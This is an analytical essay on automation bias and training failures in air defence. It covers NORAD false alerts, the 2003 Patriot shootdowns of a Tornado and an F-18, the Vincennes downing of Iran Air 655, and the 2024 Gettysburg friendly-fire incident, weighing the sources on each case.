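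Two false alerts in June 1980 came closer to automation bias. A faulty chip at NORAD inserted the number 2 at random into messages that should have shown zero attacking missiles. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack, but the duty controller still told bomber crews to start their engines, following instructions to alert them at any indication of attack. Afterwards, the command told duty officers to compare NORAD's messages with direct sensor data first, under most conditions. The organisation's rules had called for operators to act on the computer's output, so the controller's judgement alone was not to blame.

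The *Muavenet* and Hawaii cases were failures of communication. No computer recommended firing at the Turkish ship, and the missile crew trusted a person. But like an operator who cannot check a label, they received a target without the evidence behind it. The Taiwan case was mainly mode confusion, possibly with an element of automation bias. The system chose which missiles to launch, and the sergeant did not stop it from choosing a live one, though it is unclear whether he noticed.

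These incidents therefore provide little evidence of how often operators overtrust a label that looks correct. They show more directly how an exercise can leave people with a mistaken understanding of the situation that careful work at the console will not correct. A Patriot crew's error in 2003, when it made its launchers ready without expecting the weapon to fire, belongs partly to this group.

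### Separation, labels, interlocks and wording

Testing on separate equipment removes the route by which test data reached NORAD's displays, and GAO expected this to prevent a repeat. But it cannot protect crews who must train on the real system.

NORAD's successors in missile warning have a dedicated unit to keep exercises from being mistaken for real attacks. *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an undated article by Air Force writer Dave Smith, describes an 18-member team that reconfigures the live warning systems so that radars and command centres can join exercises safely. The team handles about 150 configurations a year, uses at least six people each time and keeps all participants on one voice call. Smith reports no incident in any exercise it has overseen since 1980, but that record comes from the unit itself, and his account of the 1979 false alarm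 is unreliable in places. He writes that the centres notified the president, but the call went to Carter's national security adviser, who had not yet phoned Carter when the alarm proved false.

Armed forces publish little about how weapon displays separate simulated tracks from live ones on the same screen. In principle, a designer could mark the whole screen or each track. A banner across the screen shows the crew that training is on but does not help them spot a real aircraft among the simulated ones. Marking each track does, and software could also block the launch of a live missile at a marked target. That rule might have stopped the launch in Taiwan, where the console let the crew fire a real missile at invented targets.

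Test messages also need to be distinguishable from real warnings. Before June 1980, NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A single faulty chip could therefore turn a line check into a false attack warning. NORAD changed the format so that line checks carried no missile numbers.

A physical interlock, such as a plug or a switch that breaks the firing circuit, protects against slips of the hand and wrong mode settings, but not against someone who thinks the weapon should be live. The *Saratoga*'s crew deliberately armed their launcher because they believed the order was real, and Taiwan's crew connected live missiles because they thought the examiners wanted it. Interlocks work best when someone who knows what is planned controls them. They also slow the response to an attack, which is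 why the US Navy allowed some ships to keep Sea Sparrow ready in 1992.

Fixed wording deals with the failure on the *Saratoga* more directly, if everyone learns the same meanings. The Court of Inquiry also recommended that crews repeat orders back. This catches misheard words but would not have helped with "arm and tune", which everyone heard correctly but understood differently. Repeating the purpose as well, as in "arm and tune for live firing", would have given the officers a chance to object.

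## Patriot: training to trust the system, and the reforms after 2003

By 2003, the US Army had spent a decade teaching Patriot crews to leave ballistic missiles to the weapon's automatic mode and to believe its labels. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that year, and a misunderstood order also contributed to the second shootdown. Much of the public evidence about the training comes from Hawley, who warned the Army about it in 1992 and led its research into crew vigilance after the shootdowns.

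### Confidence after 1991

While the Army was developing Patriot, some of its planners wanted crews to use the automatic mode routinely. Hawley worked on studies that found the mode's Safeguard logic too unreliable with unusual or ambiguous tracks for use against aircraft. At first, the Army reserved the mode for possible Cold War emergencies.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, later told Congress that Patriot had missed at a high rate. Crews also described near misses in which the automatic mode had mislabelled friendly aircraft. In Hawley's view, the Army still came out of the war overconfident. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. If an organisation counts only the friendly aircraft it shoots down, it will record a near miss as a success, and its trust in the system can rise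 when it ought to fall.

Hawley drafted a paper on these dangers in 1992 but made no headway with the people who developed Patriot and its training. The Army published a version in 2005 as *The Human Side of Automation*. A warrant officer who had investigated the shootdowns told Hawley the 1992 draft had predicted everything that happened. Hawley, however, thinks his field can predict the kinds of error a system will produce but is very weak at predicting how many there will be or when.

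### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, describes the information the battery's operators had.

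| What the battery had to go on | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| A symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it | The Tornado had begun its descent, and its flight path fitted the computer's criteria |
| No reply to its encrypted IFF query | The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show |
| No codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used | The battery may have had trouble getting them without a direct link to its battalion |
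| A radio relay through a neighbouring battery | Its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States |

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world. The RAF board thought they should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It named eight contributory factors, one of which was Patriot's firing doctrine and training. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but its training had focused on generic threats and included little on Iraqi threats or on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

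US Central Command, which ran the war, also blamed the failed transponder. According to the Pentagon news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than ten seconds. The Ministry's figure seems more reliable, since the RAF board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, while Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The crew could have radioed the neighbouring battery in a minute, but could have done little in ten seconds except accept or reject the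 label.

The crew's behaviour fits the definition of automation bias only loosely, because the crew did check the IFF. But that check added almost no information, because the computer had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the track as a missile. Anyone who treats the missile label and the missing reply as separate signs of hostility counts the same evidence twice. A crew can avoid this only if its training covers how the computer classifies tracks.

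### The F-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Returning a launcher to ready therefore both prepared the weapon and authorized it to fire.

On 2 April, two US Navy F-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what followed, and Hawley explains the order that led to the launch.

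1. A Patriot battery reported one of the jets to the battalion's command post as an Iraqi missile, and the command post also designated it a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same object, and decided that it and the troops it was defending were the target.
3. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries prepared to fire.
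4. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or did not remember. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired.
5. The jet came down and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Central Command's summary says that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which leaves out the misunderstanding. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports Hawley's version. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion before the shootdown, and his unnamed sources also describe an order to bring up the launchers followed by an automatic launch. His report is less reliable on the Tornado, because he writes in one passage that it appeared on radar as a ballistic missile and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile.

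Hawley's accounts of the computer's error differ. In 2007 he wrote that it had misclassified the F-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track that matched no real object. On this account, the Patriot missile flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile, and found the F-18 instead. Central Command's summary supports the 2007 account, since it describes the batteries detecting the plane and mistaking it for a missile.

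The difference affects what training could have done. If the computer had mislabelled a real jet, the track's data should have shown an aircraft's speed, and a crew that knew to look could have caught the mistake. Riggs writes that operators could call up this data by pressing a tab, but that the missiles had launched before anyone did. A false track, one with no real object, might not have shown an aircraft's speed, so the same check could have seemed to confirm the threat. To catch that mistake, crews would have needed practice with false tracks.

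Agreement between the displays made matters worse because, according to Central Command, each report made the operators more confident in the others. Suppose that one suspicious track in 100 is a real missile, and that a display is ten times as likely to show a missile when there is one as when there isn't. If three displays make their mistakes independently and all show a missile, the chance that it is real is about 91 per cent. If the same cause misleads all three, they give no more evidence than one display, and the chance is about 9 per cent. A crew that doesn't know what causes false tracks cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

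A third battery, about 100 miles further south, nearly shot down the other F-18. Riggs's sources say that its display also reclassified the jet from an unknown track to a ballistic missile, and that the battery received orders to launch. Its officers had more time because they were further from the front, and they waited to examine the flight data and held fire. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not check people's memories against a recording.

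According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get that approval. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily no more missiles came.

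### Two in eleven

In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two were of the friendly aircraft, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked for Hawley's study because he found that rate unacceptable.

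The figure is a poor guide to how often Patriot would hit friendly aircraft in another war. With only 11 engagements, the count is consistent with a long-run share anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent. The figure also leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone. If Patriot radars tracked 10,000 friendly flights, for example, the crews wrongly engaged 0.02 per cent of them.

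### What the simulators left out

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley writes that the developers never fully fixed the problem, and that information about it did not reach operator training or the crews' written procedures. Users kept believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. He describes the culture of the time as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

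The battalion that later shot down the F-18 saw many false missile tracks in Kuwait in the weeks before the invasion. Commanders and soldiers told Riggs they had never seen anything like them. He once watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the crew not to shoot, and soldiers said they had come close to hitting a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer said at briefings that he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice. That would be unsurprising if the tracks came from interference at the radar, because a training system that feeds invented tracks straight to the displays bypasses the radar.

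*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides, also states that the console simulators did not train crews for false targets. The slides cite no source for this, so they add little to Riggs's account.

Another Patriot battery had seen false tracks in Jordan before the invasion. In an internal briefing that it put online by mistake, the Army admitted that nobody had told the units in Kuwait, and that doing so could have reduced the problem.

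By 2 April, however, the battalion was no longer inexperienced. Its soldiers had seen false tracks for weeks and had tried to work out how to tell them from real ones. After Patriot shot down its first Iraqi missile on 20 March, a soldier in the control station told Riggs that he had at first wondered whether it was real. The false track that led to White's death seemed credible partly because it didn't resemble the earlier ones, some of which the crew had learned to recognise.

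Trust fell quickly afterwards. The next day, while the same battery was out of contact with the command post, its display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they did not trust the system. Riggs's sources thought the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one had been a missile, the battery might have let it through.

### What the inquiries said about training

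The Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for relying on "rote drills" instead of developing judgement, and objected to giving such a lethal weapon to "crews trained to such a limited standard". It also criticised the Patriot community's "fascination with and blind faith in technology". The full reports are classified, and these phrases are public mainly because Hawley and his colleagues quoted them.

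Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory agreed, and put much of the blame on decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Before the war, training had concentrated on certifying crews for the operational rota. It relied on drills, which suit tasks with a fixed sequence, such as setting up a launcher, but not an air battle, where events follow no set order. Army personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the control stations.

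The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot in 2004. It wanted operators to have more awareness and control of engagements, and recommended training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) quote this advice in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, but warn that if trainers simply add the events of 2003 to their scenarios, crews will learn those events as another routine. Trainees also start to recognise a scenario after about three uses, and then play to beat it.

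Hawley and his colleagues compared the time that operators spent preparing for the job.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer in a control station | About 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer in the equivalent job | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft between airports | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the American enlisted operators' initial course covered maintenance. The team cited an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. Even a trainee who practised 40 hours a week for eight months would get only about 1,400 hours. Norman's number is only a rule of thumb, and the comparison doesn't include error rates. The Israeli total also includes time working in more junior jobs. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that either the Israelis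 or the air traffic controllers had found the right length. Their figures show that the Army required much less preparation than organisations with similar jobs, but they don't show that longer training would have saved the two aircraft.

Hawley wrote or helped to write nearly all of these accounts, so they are not fully independent of one another, and he had a stake in showing that his 1992 warning had been right. The RAF board reached a similar view of the training through its own inquiry, which makes his account more believable. But the board treated training as one cause among several, and a working transponder would have saved the Tornado however the crew had been trained.

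### Weapon Safe and deliberate practice

The Army later replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby with a control setting called Weapon Safe. With this setting on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. Bringing a launcher to ready no longer gives permission to fire, which should prevent a repeat of the tactical director's mistake. But Weapon Safe doesn't help operators judge whether a label is right, so a crew that believes every label will still consent to every shot.

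Hawley's team worked with the Army's air-defence school on another approach to training, based on deliberate practice, in which trainees repeatedly work on specific skills while an expert watches and corrects them. Patriot units did most of their training on the weapon's embedded trainer. According to the team, much of this was closer to free play, with little supervision or useful feedback. Crews who went on to a more advanced facility often needed remedial lessons first.

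For the demonstration with an operational unit, the team supplied stand-alone equipment, new lessons and expert soldiers as instructors. Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that the training was effective and well received. His article gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, and his team had designed the training it was judging. The demonstration therefore makes a reasonable case for a proper trial but doesn't show how much the method improves decisions.

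Units could now get stand-alone trainers, but by 2011 the Army had done little to reorganise its lessons around deliberate practice, which Hawley considered the most important part of the reform. Frequent moves between jobs also made it hard for operators to become expert.

By 2017, trainees were practising scenarios like the 2003 incidents and learning to query the system about its labels. The Army had also added oversight to the chain of people who approve an engagement, but it had not substantially lengthened training. Hawley thought perhaps the most important change was that the Army had accepted the system could be wrong.

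### Similar errors in later tests

A 2006 test of new Patriot software, Post-Deployment Build 6, gave an early indication of how far the reforms had got. The software was meant to fix many of the faults that had appeared in 2003. The Army also used the test to try out a new battalion-level centre to control firing, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage engagements alone. Hawley's team watched the crews prepare and saw them complete the scheduled training without reaching the required standard.

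According to Hawley, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The computer dropped tracks or matched them incorrectly, and units lost their network links. Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. But the request to release the software to units mostly did not address these problems. Hawley saw this as part of a longer pattern in which officials classed human errors in tests as training issues to fix later, then mostly did not fix them.

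The test showed that correcting the known faults had not been enough, but because the crews were poorly prepared, it can't separate the software's share of the trouble from the training's. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, also found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard called for.

In 2017, Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not seen or trained for. His team had feared this in 2006, when it warned against turning surprises into routine. Hawley gives no rates, so readers cannot tell from his account whether the errors had become less common.

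### Twenty-nine Patriot soldiers

Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019). Each ranked eight problems by how much harm they could do to a mission, from 1 (least harmful) to 8 (most harmful).

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
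| Failing to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing and neglecting others | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
| Running the system's settings and controlling fire at the same time | 2.8 |

Most of the soldiers ranked automation bias low, explaining that their training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they would not simply give in to the system. This could mean the reforms had worked, but it is weak evidence because people can follow a machine more than their opinion of it suggests, as the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment did. Drzymala and colleagues recorded the soldiers' opinions about harm and did not test whether they would catch a wrong label.

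Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on Patriot, worried about automation bias more than the others did. The researchers suspected that people who know the system better are more aware of how it can mislead them, but the groups were too small for a statistical comparison. Scores for automation bias varied more than those for any other problem, ranging from 1 to 8.

The top and near-bottom rankings may be less contradictory than they look. The interviews suggested that poor understanding of the system can cause automation bias, because an operator who doesn't know how a fault or the surroundings affect a track has no reason to doubt the track. A soldier who ranks poor understanding first may therefore be including the wrong shots it causes through automation bias.

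Soldiers who ranked track identification low pointed out that no one has to identify a track alone. In the F-18 case, however, three sets of operators agreed on the same mistake, so sharing the task is not a reliable safeguard.

Many soldiers said they had learned how Patriot works largely by teaching themselves on deployment, when they had time with the equipment. They also learn to stay vigilant on deployment. Operators in the field work for 12 to 24 hours at a time, but home training rarely includes long watches. The more experienced soldiers recognised that people rely more on the automation as a long watch goes on.

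The researchers recommended teaching why the system acts as it does, as well as how to operate it. They also wanted instructors to score the skills behind a decision, because existing evaluations often scored outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile or avoided friendly fire.

### When the crew only agrees

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. If a crew catches a share c of the computer's wrong hostile labels, friendly aircraft face 1 − c of the risk they would face from the computer alone. In these terms, Hawley claims that poor training brings c close to zero, so a person at the console adds delay but almost no protection.

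The evidence supports only a weaker claim. Skitka's students had only brief practice and still refused about a third of the wrong directives, although they had instruments that they knew to be right. The Patriot battery that held fire on the second F-18 belonged to the same force as the battery at the front and saw the same kind of label. If Riggs's sources are right, it was able to hold fire because it had more time. Training and time probably work together, since a crew that has practised checking the label needs less time to do it.

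A mass missile attack can make even a good check too slow. Suppose 20 ballistic missiles arrive within a minute, and an operator needs ten seconds to check and approve each engagement. The operator can approve only six, and the other 14 are not engaged unless the system may fire without approval. Hawley accepts automatic fire here, and warns that operators who distrust the system may restrict it too much. The firing-threshold formula also supports automatic fire in this case, because almost every track is hostile and failing to engage one could kill many people.

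An attack is harder to handle in airspace that friendly aircraft are also using. A crew can let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles and keep the decision on aircraft for itself, but this fails to protect aircraft when the computer mistakes one for a missile or aims at a missile that isn't there. The batteries that faced the F-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, and the computer had classified the threat as a ballistic missile.

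Hawley wants longer and harder training, but he also thinks that expecting crews to supervise such a complex system reliably is in many respects unreasonable. If he is right about that, better-trained crews would make fewer errors, but automatic fire would still not be safe around friendly aircraft. Commanders would also have to keep friendly aircraft away from the batteries, or accept that some enemy missiles will get through while crews check their targets.

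Mixed attacks of this kind are still a problem for air defence. On 1 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), released the next day. All six aircrew ejected safely. The announcement did not identify the weapon or the cause, so it is not evidence about Patriot or its training.

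## Aegis: the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. They made nearly the opposite mistake to the Patriot crews of 2003, who believed a computer that was wrong. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off, but crew members told their captain that it was a fighter diving towards the ship. In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, fired on two American jets, believing that failing equipment was working.

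### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the data tapes from the USS *Vincennes* with the crew's testimony. Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport shared by airliners and military aircraft, 27 minutes late for a short trip to Dubai. The *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian small boats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointing at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell around the combat information centre, where the crew worked at consoles.

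| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet | Treated it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 6.50 | 34 miles away, climbing through 6,160 feet | Reported an F-14 fighter |
| 6.51 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | Told the task force that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 6.52 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet | Kept sending warnings, and the captain held fire |
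| 6.53 | 15 miles away at about 11,000 feet | Began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 6.54 | 12 miles away, climbing past 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |

The missiles hit the aircraft 38 seconds after the captain turned the key. It was at 13,500 feet and still climbing, inside its assigned air corridor and about three and a half miles from the centreline.

Aegis could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to. The task force's orders required ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 was a suspect from the start.

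### How an airliner became an F-14

The F-14 report came from an IFF reading that the crew matched to the wrong aircraft. Civil and military aircraft both answer IFF queries in Mode III, as the airliner did throughout its flight, while Mode II is for military aircraft. The identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s.

He had selected the airliner's track as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF readout covered a fixed area that he had to move by hand, and it stayed over Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, and the investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply. The main Aegis computer, which matches replies to tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply for the airliner.

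This first step resembles a commission error. The supervisor accepted one device's reading, and the rest of the team did not compare it with the main computer's record. The tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III, but the F-14 label stayed. One officer told the captain that it was possibly a commercial aircraft. The captain acknowledged him, and nobody else disputed the label.

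### The descent that did not happen

The altitude reports on the ship's internal voice circuit were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began to report that it was descending, although his console would have shown a steady climb. The captain turned the firing key about 20 seconds later.

His reports went to the officer whom the captain had made his main adviser on air defence. That officer passed them on as fact without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He said of the colleagues who had given him the information, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was concentrating on the boats, and the large screen he used could not show altitude in real time.

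Several witnesses later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The investigators traced one of these memories to after the missiles hit, when the wreck fell through that height. The crew members' agreement that the aircraft was descending is therefore weak evidence that it was, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had reached the view independently. The Pentagon's first public account had repeated the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor.

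Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They attributed the difference to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person fits data to an event they already expect. On this account, once the coordinator had heard that the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted later information to match an attack.

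The evidence for this is indirect. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and inferred a mental process from a wrong report. The investigation also suggested a simpler possibility, that the coordinator confused altitude with range, which was decreasing, or read out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Even then, expectation could have mattered, because a crew expecting an airliner would have been more likely to question a reported dive.

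Investigators could establish what information was available to the captain, his adviser and the officer directing the ship's weapons, but not what they had looked at, because the tapes did not record what each had called up on their displays.

### Whether the altitude mattered

Crowe thought a correct altitude probably would not have changed the captain's decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. They disagreed, in effect, about how sure the captain was before he heard that report.

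Suppose that 80 per cent of attackers, but only 5 per cent of airliners, would be descending at that point. If the captain had thought a fighter and an airliner equally likely before the report, a reported descent would raise the chance of a fighter to 94 per cent, and a reported climb would lower it to 17 per cent. If he had already been 95 per cent sure of a fighter, the chance would be 99.7 per cent after a reported descent and 80 per cent after a reported climb, and he might well have fired either way. He had the task force commander's agreement to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Waiting suggests he had real doubt, which supports Crist's view, although the shrinking distance also put pressure on him to act.

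Most of the other signs could not separate a fighter from an airliner:

- Both could take off from Bandar Abbas and fly towards the ship.
- Both might ignore the warnings. The task force's own briefing told ships that neither Iranian military aircraft nor airliners would answer on the military distress frequency, and investigators thought that the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civil one.
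- Neither had to give off radar signals that the ship could detect. An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the airliner's weather radar had a narrow beam that the ship was unlikely to pick up.
- The recorded speed of about 380 knots fitted an F-14 on patrol and was close to an Airbus's normal climbing speed.

Altitude and the IFF code were more informative, but the captain received wrong information about both. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from his computer system. But the captain and his adviser were relying on other people to read Aegis for them, so he had not chosen to distrust the system.

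### Where the expectation came from

U.S. Department of Defense investigators judged the crew adequately trained, and the ship had the Navy's highest readiness ratings when it deployed. The crew's exercises are better evidence of what it had learned to expect. One in February 1988 simulated an escort mission in the Gulf and included defence against terrorist aircraft and small boats. In May, off the Philippines, the crew fired two missiles, practised against fast patrol boats and faced 17 attacking aircraft in a single exercise.

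The crew in that last exercise had to pick out the attackers among ordinary air traffic, which was good practice in principle. But the crew told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, an encrypted IFF code that American military aircraft use. Neither an airliner nor an Iranian fighter could give a valid Mode IV reply, so practice with that cue did little to help them tell one from the other. The Navy also sent the ship early, so it missed two exercises that crews bound for the Gulf normally completed.

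Briefings and orders told the crew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas a week earlier and that an attack was possible over the 4 July weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate *Stark* in 1987. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a sea battle on 18 April 1988, so the crew had a precedent for aircraft joining a fight with boats.

The standing rules went further and named a suicide attack as the most serious threat, most likely from a craft "operating in a 'normal' manner up to the point of attack". A crew that applies this literally can treat ordinary behaviour as suspicious, and then almost nothing an airliner does will convince them it is harmless. In the firing-threshold formula, such a briefing both raises the estimated threat rate and weakens the evidence.

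The crew had less information about airliners. The ship's arrival briefing covered commercial traffic only in general terms, and the task force first sent flight schedules on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. The identification supervisor checked the schedule when the track appeared, but the flight was running late.

Experience in the Gulf also gave operators reason to expect military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft accounted for 125 of those challenges and airliners for two. An operator judging from challenges alone would expect about 60 Iranian military aircraft for every airliner. But the region had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, far more than the number of military aircraft being challenged. This comparison is rough, because one aircraft may receive several challenges and the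 figures cover the whole task force. Military aircraft were also not necessarily attacking, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February.

The briefings and recent events explain better than the exercises do why the crew expected an F-14 that morning. The effect of training is easier to see in how the team worked. The captain had reorganised his air-defence team for the Gulf, giving his adviser much of the anti-air warfare coordinator's work, and the crew had practised the arrangement on the way there. Crist wrote that previous training and drills gave the captain no reason to foresee that the arrangement would break down.

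The new arrangement left less experienced people in the coordinator's post. The officer there on 3 July had learned the job only by doing it, and in the last minute he repeatedly pressed buttons that the system rejected. The medical team thought the petty officer saw him as a weak leader and took over part of his role, which gave the false reports more authority. The exercises had evidently not included a trusted colleague who was confidently wrong.

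The investigation found no culpable conduct by anyone in the crew. The Defense Secretary approved its findings and told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure, according to a memo in the U.S. Department of Defense file.

### Testing a first assessment

Crist suggested that the Navy study the effects of stress on crews of ships like the *Vincennes* and build measures of human performance into its battle simulations. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme on these problems, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which worked on displays for combat centres and training for their teams. One of its training methods taught officers to treat a first assessment as a story to test. They looked for evidence that did not fit, asked what they would have to assume to explain it away, and planned for being wrong if time allowed.

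The crew of the *Vincennes* had time for some tests of this kind. Someone queried the aircraft again, which took seconds, and reading its altitude from a console would have been just as quick. The crew could also have asked the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, which was tracking the same aircraft. Sailors there saw it climbing, at least one took it for a scheduled airliner, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship. They had good reason to be calmer, since the *Sides* was not in the gunfight and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

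Crowe argued that the false Mode II reading was not critical, because an attacker could send Mode III as a disguise and the track would have stayed "assumed hostile" anyway. If he was right, checking the reading would not have changed the decision, so teaching the crew to check would have achieved little until commanders also told them what evidence was enough to clear an aircraft. Crist ordered a correction to the rule that labelled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

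Crowe wanted the adviser or the coordinator to confirm any report that changed the assessment of an aircraft just before firing, such as a report that it was descending. An instructor can drill this by giving a crew one false report and noting whether anyone checks it against the console. Simulator tests can show whether training makes officers check more often, but not whether they would still check in a real attack.

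### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The second passed within about 100 feet of another. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times describes weeks of equipment trouble before the shootdown. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their tracks, had become noticeably worse and often failed. The IFF system also had a series of faults, which the strike group left largely unaddressed. On the night of the shootdown, Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. It came back more than two hours before the *Gettysburg* fired.

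The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that American forces were fighting, responded to that evening's strikes sooner than planners had expected. Commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain enough that he called his superiors. When the jets flew back, observers on the cruiser thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship's displays marked the two jets "unknown", and the crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

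The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes further problems that coincided. The watch was changing over, and a helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced its radar coverage. The ship's IFF and the radar on the carrier's early-warning aircraft both malfunctioned. The article also says that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with these malfunctions or with the $55 million that the Navy later spent correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

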